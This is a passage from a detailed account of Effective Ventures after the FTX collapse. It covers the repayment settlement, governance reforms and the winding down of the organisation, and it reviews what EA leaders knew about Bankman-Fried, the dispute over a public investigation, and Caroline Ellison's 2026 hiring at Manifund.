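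For EV UK this was roughly the amount it had set aside a year earlier. EV as a whole was in a more awkward position, because its projects had already spent some of their FTX money. EV said that every dollar in the settlement had either come from FTX or been set aside for the purpose with the donor's knowledge and support, but it did not name any such donor. The assurance mattered for fundraising, since few people would give to a malaria or careers charity if they thought the money might go to a crypto exchange's creditors.

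EV UK took independent legal advice before agreeing to pay, and told the Commission only after it had decided. Kagan, who disagreed with the boards on many other matters, supported the repayment. The sum did not include Bankman-Fried's much earlier gifts from his Jane Street salary. EV also lost the millions more that its projects had expected from FTX over the following years.

### New rules and the faults behind them

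EV first dealt with its lack of chief executives, because committees of volunteers were too slow in a crisis. EV UK appointed Howie Lempel as interim chief executive in November 2022, and EV US appointed Robinson in January 2023. By Robinson's count, this cut the number of main decision-makers from seven to two. The charities also signed an agreement on how to share staff and information while remaining independent of each other, which would have been much easier to do before one of them was under investigation.

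Robinson later became chief executive of CEA as well, while CEA was still part of EV. He acknowledged that two people should hold the two jobs, and said he would withdraw from decisions where the jobs conflicted, such as the terms on which CEA left. EV had searched for a long time for someone to replace him at EV US, without success. It had found a full-time manager for each charity, but it still gave one person several roles, as it had in the past.

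The mistake Robinson found most embarrassing was that in 2022 some projects spent money in anticipation of grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Because the projects were all legally part of EV, they were spending EV's general funds, which nobody had allocated to them. When FTX failed, the grants never arrived. EV now has rules on when a project may spend money, and requires each project to keep a reserve so that it does not run out of money in a disorderly way and leave the others to pay its bills.

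Readers of Robinson's account noticed that this danger did not depend on fraud. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen steeply during 2022, and an honest exchange might also have had to cut its giving. Relying so heavily on one company in such an unstable industry was a mistake in itself. One reader added that controls can do little about a sudden and lasting loss of half a charity's income, and that a charity that could easily absorb such a loss is probably holding too much money.

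EV had a policy for checking donors before the collapse, but Robinson could not tell how much work anyone had put into it. EV now checks everyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000, which is less than 0.1% of what the two charities received in 2023. It also keeps a list of people whose money it will not take, and is more willing than before to refuse donors because of their character, even without evidence of a crime. At least one project has decided not to approach a donor as a result. By October 2024, EV had not returned any gifts on these grounds.

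Robinson thinks EV's donor checks would probably not have uncovered the fraud at FTX. The database EV uses relies mainly on court cases and published reports of wrongdoing, and in early 2022 there were none against Bankman-Fried. Finding the hole in FTX's accounts would have taken at least an audit by financial experts, which a charity has no power to impose on a donor. The checks' attention to character might have done more, since people in EA had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried's conduct at Alameda since 2018. But that depends on how the trustees would have judged those complaints when he was worth billions and had the backing of reputable investors. In the discussion under MacAskill's reflections, one commenter argued that gifts of tens of millions a year need checks designed for the individual case. EV's $50,000 threshold determines which donors are checked, but does not by itself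 make the checks on the largest donors more thorough.

The new conflict-of-interest rules address the Commission's criticism most directly. New trustees must list investments, gifts, hospitality and close relationships with anyone at EV or a related body. The boards ask about conflicts before every vote and send a reminder each year. Staff must report personal relationships that could affect hiring, grants or management. The old policy was mostly not put into practice, and trustees did not usually suggest that a fellow trustee leave the room. A trustee who served both before and after the collapse told Robinson that making this suggestion had become easier. Robinson now worries slightly about trustees standing aside when they don't need to, which deprives a very small board of their votes.

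EV's whistleblowing policy had also lacked clear procedures, and some staff may not have known about it. EV made the policy easier to find, named several people staff could take concerns to, and set up anonymous forms that go straight to the boards. It does not promise complete secrecy, because some investigations cannot proceed without revealing who complained. Habryka had written that he knew of no whistleblowing system at any major EA organisation. By Robinson's account EV did have one, though it may not have publicised it well. The changes are worthwhile but have little to do with the fraud, because the people who committed it worked at FTX and Alameda, where no EV policy applied.

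Several of these reforms reflect Robinson's belief that EA organisations undervalue professional experience compared with intelligence and commitment to the cause. Not all of his readers were convinced. One, who had also wanted EV to hire more outsiders, had made a spreadsheet of every major problem at EV and whether experts from outside EA had helped. The experts had done better in some cases and worse in about as many. A second person who had tried the same exercise also got mixed results. Another commenter suspected the comparison was unfair to the experts, who may have arrived only after insiders had created the problem. Robinson replied that the hard part is knowing in advance which jobs need which kind of person.

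### Closing Effective Ventures

After a year of reform, the boards had decided that EV's structure was the problem. When it announced the settlement, EV said it would turn all its projects into independent organisations. Robinson wrote in October 2024 that it would also not take on new projects.

Robinson's explanation starts with legal risk. A large fiscal sponsor is an attractive target for lawsuits because it holds a lot of money and does many things that somebody might object to, and each project was exposed to the risks the others took. EV had never told projects, when they joined, how much risk it would accept, so every rule it made afterwards was a compromise that annoyed someone.

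Most of the projects wanted to leave. Separate boards would also give each project closer attention than trustees responsible for a dozen could. Robinson saw very little benefit in having the Centre for the Governance of AI and Longview Philanthropy in the same legal entity. However, small organisations would have to run their own payroll and accounts, and he still thinks there is room for a fiscal sponsor serving EA. He would rather someone built a new one than repaired EV, with its two boards, two chief executives and damaged reputation.

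The separation had to wait for the settlement, because EV could hardly have handed its assets to new organisations while the FTX estate had a claim on them. Announcements soon followed. 80,000 Hours announced its plans to leave on 18 December 2023 and CEA did the same on 18 January 2024, according to the dates listed under *EV updates*. EV expected the whole process to take up to two years. A reader who asked whether EV would survive complained of getting no answer. Robinson later thought that both charities would probably wind down gradually and dissolve.

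By October 2024 several projects had left EV, and the Centre for the Governance of AI and Longview no longer shared a legal entity. CEA and 80,000 Hours were still part of EV, and EA Funds was still working out its future arrangements. Departing projects could use EV's new policies as a starting point. The person who had led Giving What We Can through the crisis credited EV's staff with helping it have sound governance from its first day as an independent organisation.

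EV UK was still a registered charity in March 2025, when its entry in the Charity Commission's register, *Trustees EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*, listed three trustees: Lincoln Quirk (appointed in May 2023), Rose (February 2024) and Patrick Gruban (March 2024). The two years EV had allowed itself ran out at the end of 2025. It is unclear whether every project had left by then, and whether either charity still exists.

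## What leaders knew, and the dispute over a public investigation

EV hired Mintz soon after FTX collapsed, when its boards did not know what the bankruptcy lawyers would demand or what EV's own people had done. Robinson later explained that EV needed the facts in case the FTX estate took it to court, and that the Charity Commission looks more favourably on charities that investigate their own problems. The boards also wanted to find out whether anyone at EV had behaved in a way that meant they should lose their influence.

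Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, had spent eleven years as a federal prosecutor in the office that prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Legal fees for this and related work came to more than $750,000, not counting EV staff time.

In December 2023, three months after Mintz finished its investigation, EV reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including employees, project leaders and trustees, knew of the fraud. EV said it would publish nothing more because the details could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could cause EV to lose legal privilege.

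The trial supports that finding. Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who had all pleaded guilty, testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. They had no obvious reason to protect anyone at EV. Cooperating witnesses can expect lighter sentences if they help convict more people, as the commenter Jason pointed out under MacAskill's reflections.

But the finding does not cover Karnofsky, who did not work for EV, and it does not establish what EV's own leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried's character. Kagan, who was on the board of EV US for the investigation's first months, described it as narrow and mainly about EV's legal exposure. Rob Bensinger first said much the same, then corrected himself after speaking to someone involved in EA's response to the collapse. He came to think the investigation had covered somewhat more, possibly including conflict-of-interest policies, but he could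 not be sure because EV had not published its scope.

### The 2018 dispute at Alameda

Most of the warnings about Bankman-Fried's character date from Alameda's first months. The firm's early staff and first big backers came largely from EA. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. In March 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* used documents from the period and interviews with seven people to describe how quickly things went wrong at Alameda.

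In early April 2018, four Alameda executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley, offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he stayed. He refused, and they left along with about half of the company's 30 employees. In a document they had prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain".

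According to four people who knew of the conversations, Mac Aulay and others complained to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. Mac Aulay told them that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had inappropriate relationships with subordinates, and had manoeuvred to own the whole firm after promising to share it.

None of the people who complained says they reported a specific crime. They could not have reported the fraud at FTX, which prosecutors say began in 2019, the year FTX opened. A former Alameda employee also writes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who quit before FTX existed had no first-hand knowledge of its dealings with Alameda.

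Forum users disagree about whether the complaints described an earlier fraud. Jason thought that lying to investors would be fraud, and that Alameda keeping all its money in one pool was a warning sign. David Manheim replied that a firm trading its own money doesn't need to separate it, and that the later trouble with customers' deposits looked to him more like incompetence. The jury had already rejected that explanation for the deposits when he wrote, but Manheim is right that a single pool was not suspicious in a firm with no customers.

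### What MacAskill and Karnofsky say they heard

MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while Mintz was investigating, and Karnofsky did not respond. In April 2024, MacAskill said he had heard about the dispute only after it was over, which contradicts TIME's sources. He remembered people describing Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and inclined to double down rather than settle for a lower return.

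MacAskill relied most on the investor closest to the dispute, who put less money into Alameda afterwards but did not pull out. He asked this investor whether Bankman-Fried should leave CEA's board, and the investor said there was no need.

Later events seemed to MacAskill to settle the matter. The people who left Alameda had expected it to fail, but it made a fortune. By 2022, some former staff and investors with old grievances were advising the Future Fund, accepting its grants or trading on FTX, and at least one kept a large part of their wealth there. After the collapse, one of Bankman-Fried's bitterest early critics told MacAskill that they too had come to think FTX had overcome its early problems. MacAskill showed a draft of his account to several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

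The commenter huw called this evidence meaningless, because anyone who stayed on good terms with FTX kept access to its money. That objection is fair for people who took grants or paid work, but it does not explain why someone would leave their savings on an exchange run by a man they thought was a thief.

Alameda's success refuted only a prediction about its business, which is the larger gap in MacAskill's reasoning. A profitable firm can have a founder who lies to investors, so the accusations of dishonesty were as strong in 2021 as they had been in 2018. MacAskill's list of what he heard includes no such accusations, though, and an anonymous forum user asked him directly whether he had heard any. On Greenberg's podcast, he said he knew of only one relationship between Bankman-Fried and a colleague at early Alameda, learned of it in 2022, and heard nothing bad about it. TIME's sources say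 that MacAskill and Beckstead were told repeatedly about Bankman-Fried's inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

Some of this may be due to whom MacAskill spoke to, since people evidently left for different reasons and he could have heard mostly the milder ones. Ben West, who was part of the management team that resigned, says his complaint was that Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for a one-on-one meeting. West checked the agenda for the buyout meeting and found no mention of Bankman-Fried refusing to tell investors about a missing $4 million, which some readers of Lewis's book had concluded was why the managers left. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, mentioned an allegation that Bankman-Fried had promised not to run a trading program unattended and then did so.

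A phone call between MacAskill and Mac Aulay in late 2018 is also in dispute. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer and a close friend of Mac Aulay, was with her at Stockholm airport when she took it. Bouscal told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay and taken Bankman-Fried's side. MacAskill has said that he later spoke to the other person on the call, who did not think he had meant to intimidate them. Bouscal based her impression on one end of the conversation and what Mac Aulay told her straight afterwards, so Mac Aulay's own account would be much stronger evidence than Bouscal's or MacAskill's.

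At the time, CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda and took no action, according to a source quoted in Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. A person CEA contacted for an internal inquiry told TIME that the inquiry took place in 2019 and that MacAskill conducted part of it. The two accounts may describe the same inquiry. Any surviving records would help show what MacAskill knew, since they would date from before anyone had a reason to play the warnings down.

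Karnofsky acknowledged the warnings much sooner, in a Vox interview in March 2023. He said he had heard from some of the people who left Alameda upset, and that one could have imagined "low-integrity behavior" from what they told him. He did not think he knew enough to expect what happened or to denounce Bankman-Fried. He found some of this regrettable in hindsight. He also had less to explain, because Open Philanthropy took no money from Bankman-Fried and did not promote him.

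### Warnings and forecasts before the collapse

A warning in July 2022 did concern a possible crime. The New Yorker reported that a member of a private Slack group for EA leaders had told the others that someone in government was investigating Bankman-Fried. The member wrote that Bankman-Fried's reputation might get "much, much worse", which would endanger EA, but admitted having no data on how likely this was. A participant said that the message drew little response beyond a few thanks, and could not imagine that the leaders had missed it. MacAskill does not recall seeing it.

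The unsourced tip was a good reason to stop tying EA's name more closely to Bankman-Fried's, even though it was not knowledge of a crime and following it up might have led nowhere. Earlier that year Musk had asked MacAskill by text whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill had answered "Very much so!" MacAskill celebrated the publication of his book with a dinner that his invitation described as "hosted by my friend, Sam Bankman-Fried".

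According to TIME, the Future Fund gave more than $160 million to EA causes in under nine months. About $33 million of it went to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million to CEA and $17.9 million to Longview.

MacAskill cites Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, as evidence that few people saw the collapse coming. In March 2022, its forecasters gave a 1.3% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year. They would presumably have given a lower figure for a huge default caused by misconduct.

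Vollmer was more worried, and in November 2021 he put the risk of customers losing money at 10% a year. He first remembered this as a risk only to investors and the Future Fund, but corrected himself after checking his records. He lowered the estimate to 5% in March 2022. He says he grew more confident because FTX had survived a fall in crypto prices, raised money from Sequoia and passed an audit. Even 5% was nearly four times the Metaculus figure, but he was thinking of hackers and bad investments rather than fraud. He lost some of his own savings when FTX failed.

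Those numbers make it very hard to argue that EA's leaders should have predicted the fraud, but they don't excuse every decision made before it. A one-in-twenty chance each year that an exchange will lose its customers' money is a good reason not to put its name on a charitable fund, whatever the cause of the loss. Vollmer knew of people who made that argument and wanted "FTX" left out of the fund's name. He also knew of warnings that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly to prop up the price of its own tokens. He told one person about all of these concerns, who later turned out to have forgotten most of them.

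In the discussion under *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, one reader asked why charities should have noticed what FTX's investors missed. Jason replied that investors had less reason to look for fraud. He argued that a fund loses the same amount whether a company fails through fraud or bad luck, while a charity that has taken stolen money may have to return it and also loses its good reputation. He did not think EA groups could have found the fraud with the access they had, but he said they could in future ask a very large donor for assurances from outside auditors. He thought the state of FTX's bank accounts would have alarmed a competent forensic accountant within days.

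### The case for a public investigation

In April 2024, Kagan called for an outside investigation, with published results, into the mistakes EA had made in its relationship with FTX. Bensinger was astonished that nobody had held one. He wrote that the movement gladly spent hundreds of hours on contests for the best criticism of EA, but would not pay a single investigator to examine the biggest disaster in its history. That summer, an anonymous forum user listed discrepancies between the leaders' statements and press reports. The user thought it extremely unlikely that any leader knew about the fraud or should have foreseen it, but argued that without an investigation nobody could tell the reasonable decisions from the mistakes.

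Bensinger's contact, who was involved in the response to FTX, gave mostly practical reasons why there had been no public investigation: people were exhausted, lawyers were telling everyone to keep quiet, and old confidentiality agreements covered some of the relevant meetings. Many leaders also thought they already knew what had happened and found it rather boring. The contact did not think leaders were protecting EA's reputation. Habryka disagreed. He thought leaders feared that a bad investigation would be worse for EA's image than none, and so demanded a standard that hardly anyone could meet.

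West also expected the results to be boring, but his objection was different. He argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, and that no bank would rely on its executives hearing the right gossip. He would rather work on real controls, such as asking companies founded to earn money for charity to adopt parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial reporting by listed companies. Habryka replied that EA's leaders were still relying on rumour, and that a study of how it failed might persuade them to stop.

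If the purpose is to catch the next fraud, West is probably right that the effort should go into controls. But Kagan was also worried about the leaders' judgement. David Mathers pointed out that "rumour" is a misleading word for what colleagues said they had seen for themselves. He wanted to know whether any leader had thought Bankman-Fried might well be dishonest and backed him anyway because the benefits looked large, which an auditing rule would not reveal.

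### Robinson's case against

When Kagan's statement appeared, Robinson had been chief executive of CEA for about six weeks and was starting a planned break. He promised a considered reply. In October 2024 he wrote that he was not convinced EV or CEA should spend resources on a public investigation.

He doubted that an investigator would find anything new and useful about FTX after the court cases and so much reporting. This is plausible for events inside FTX, but the trial was about what happened to customers' money. It did not need to establish who read the Slack warning or what CEA's trustees decided about Alameda, which is what the critics were asking.

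Robinson's point about witnesses is stronger. The people who know most risk lawsuits and public criticism if they talk, so he expected them to insist on anonymity and vague wording, which would leave readers with little reason to trust the result. Bensinger thought a report could protect innocent people while still giving the outline and many of the details. A former EV board member had also written on the forum that they would rather give their information to an investigator than post it themselves, so at least one witness was willing to talk. Others might need pressure to take part. Jason noted that private investigations usually work because an employer or another authority can penalise people who refuse, and in EA only the established organisations and funders could do that.

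Robinson also thought no investigator would satisfy everyone. Sceptics would not trust an insider, and he expected an outsider to struggle with EA's unusual social dynamics and its "unusually high" standards of evidence. The claim about standards is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's warning against EA exceptionalism, and EV had just paid an outside law firm to investigate. The former board member suggested, as a compromise, someone from within EA who had no ties to FTX and did not depend on anyone the report might criticise. Such a person would be hard to find because so much of EA's money comes from one funder, though perhaps not impossible.

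On cost, Robinson cited the $750,000 in legal fees. That figure is a poor guide to the price of what Kagan wanted, because it included related legal work and paid for a law firm. Bensinger's contact thought law firms were badly suited to the job, and one investigator working for several months would cost much less. Finding someone to commission the work was harder. In November 2023, Julia Wise of CEA, Ozzie Gooen and Sam Donald listed a comprehensive investigation among projects they would like to see, but they did not have the capacity to do it. Gooen guessed that the few people at the top of EA would in effect be investigating one another, and that they had little need for the community's trust because they controlled its funding.

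No external, published investigation of the kind Kagan wanted appears to have taken place since. The Charity Commission's inquiry covered only EV UK, and EV said in 2024 that it planned no further investigations of its own.

### Caroline Ellison at Manifund

A new argument about trust began in September 2026 over Caroline Ellison, whose part in the fraud was undisputed. Chen and Carol (2026), in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, announced that she was working for Manifund, a charity that runs a funding platform used by many people in EA. "Carol" was the name Ellison had used with Manifund's users since joining, first on a trial from 13 July and then as a full-time employee from 10 August.

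Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, wrote that he believed in redemption, and that Ellison had admitted her faults, worked to repay creditors and served her prison sentence. He also felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had paid for the retreat that drew him into EA. He said her financial skills were already useful, since she had built a tool that found several transactions wrongly recorded in Manifund's database. He apologised for the pseudonym, which he called a "minor deception", but defended using it. Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why people might not want to work with her.

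Cate Hall, one of the first to comment, thought the decision showed terrible judgement and would damage other EA organisations as well as Manifund. Another commenter, Electrace, noted that most of Chen's reasons were personal and asked whether he had considered any other candidates. Piancey (2026) reported in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* that Manifund was in a dispute with FTX at the time. Chen had wondered whether the hire could "blow up quite badly", according to Toon (2026) in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*. In November, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) used a photograph of Ellison leaving court to illustrate an attack on the whole movement.

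Giving Ellison a job is easier to defend than hiding her name. An employer can reasonably decide that someone has been punished enough, but for two months Manifund's users and donors could not decide for themselves whether to deal with her. Chen's apology suggests he partly accepted this.

On 23 November Nathan Young asked what the Future Fund and the wider community had got wrong in 2022, apart from the fraud. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) feared that a similar period of freewheeling grants had begun. He wanted somewhere for people to report concerns but did not know how to keep it from having a chilling effect. Chen replied that AI safety needed a kind of court to judge allegations against its members, because CEA's community health team did not try to play that role.
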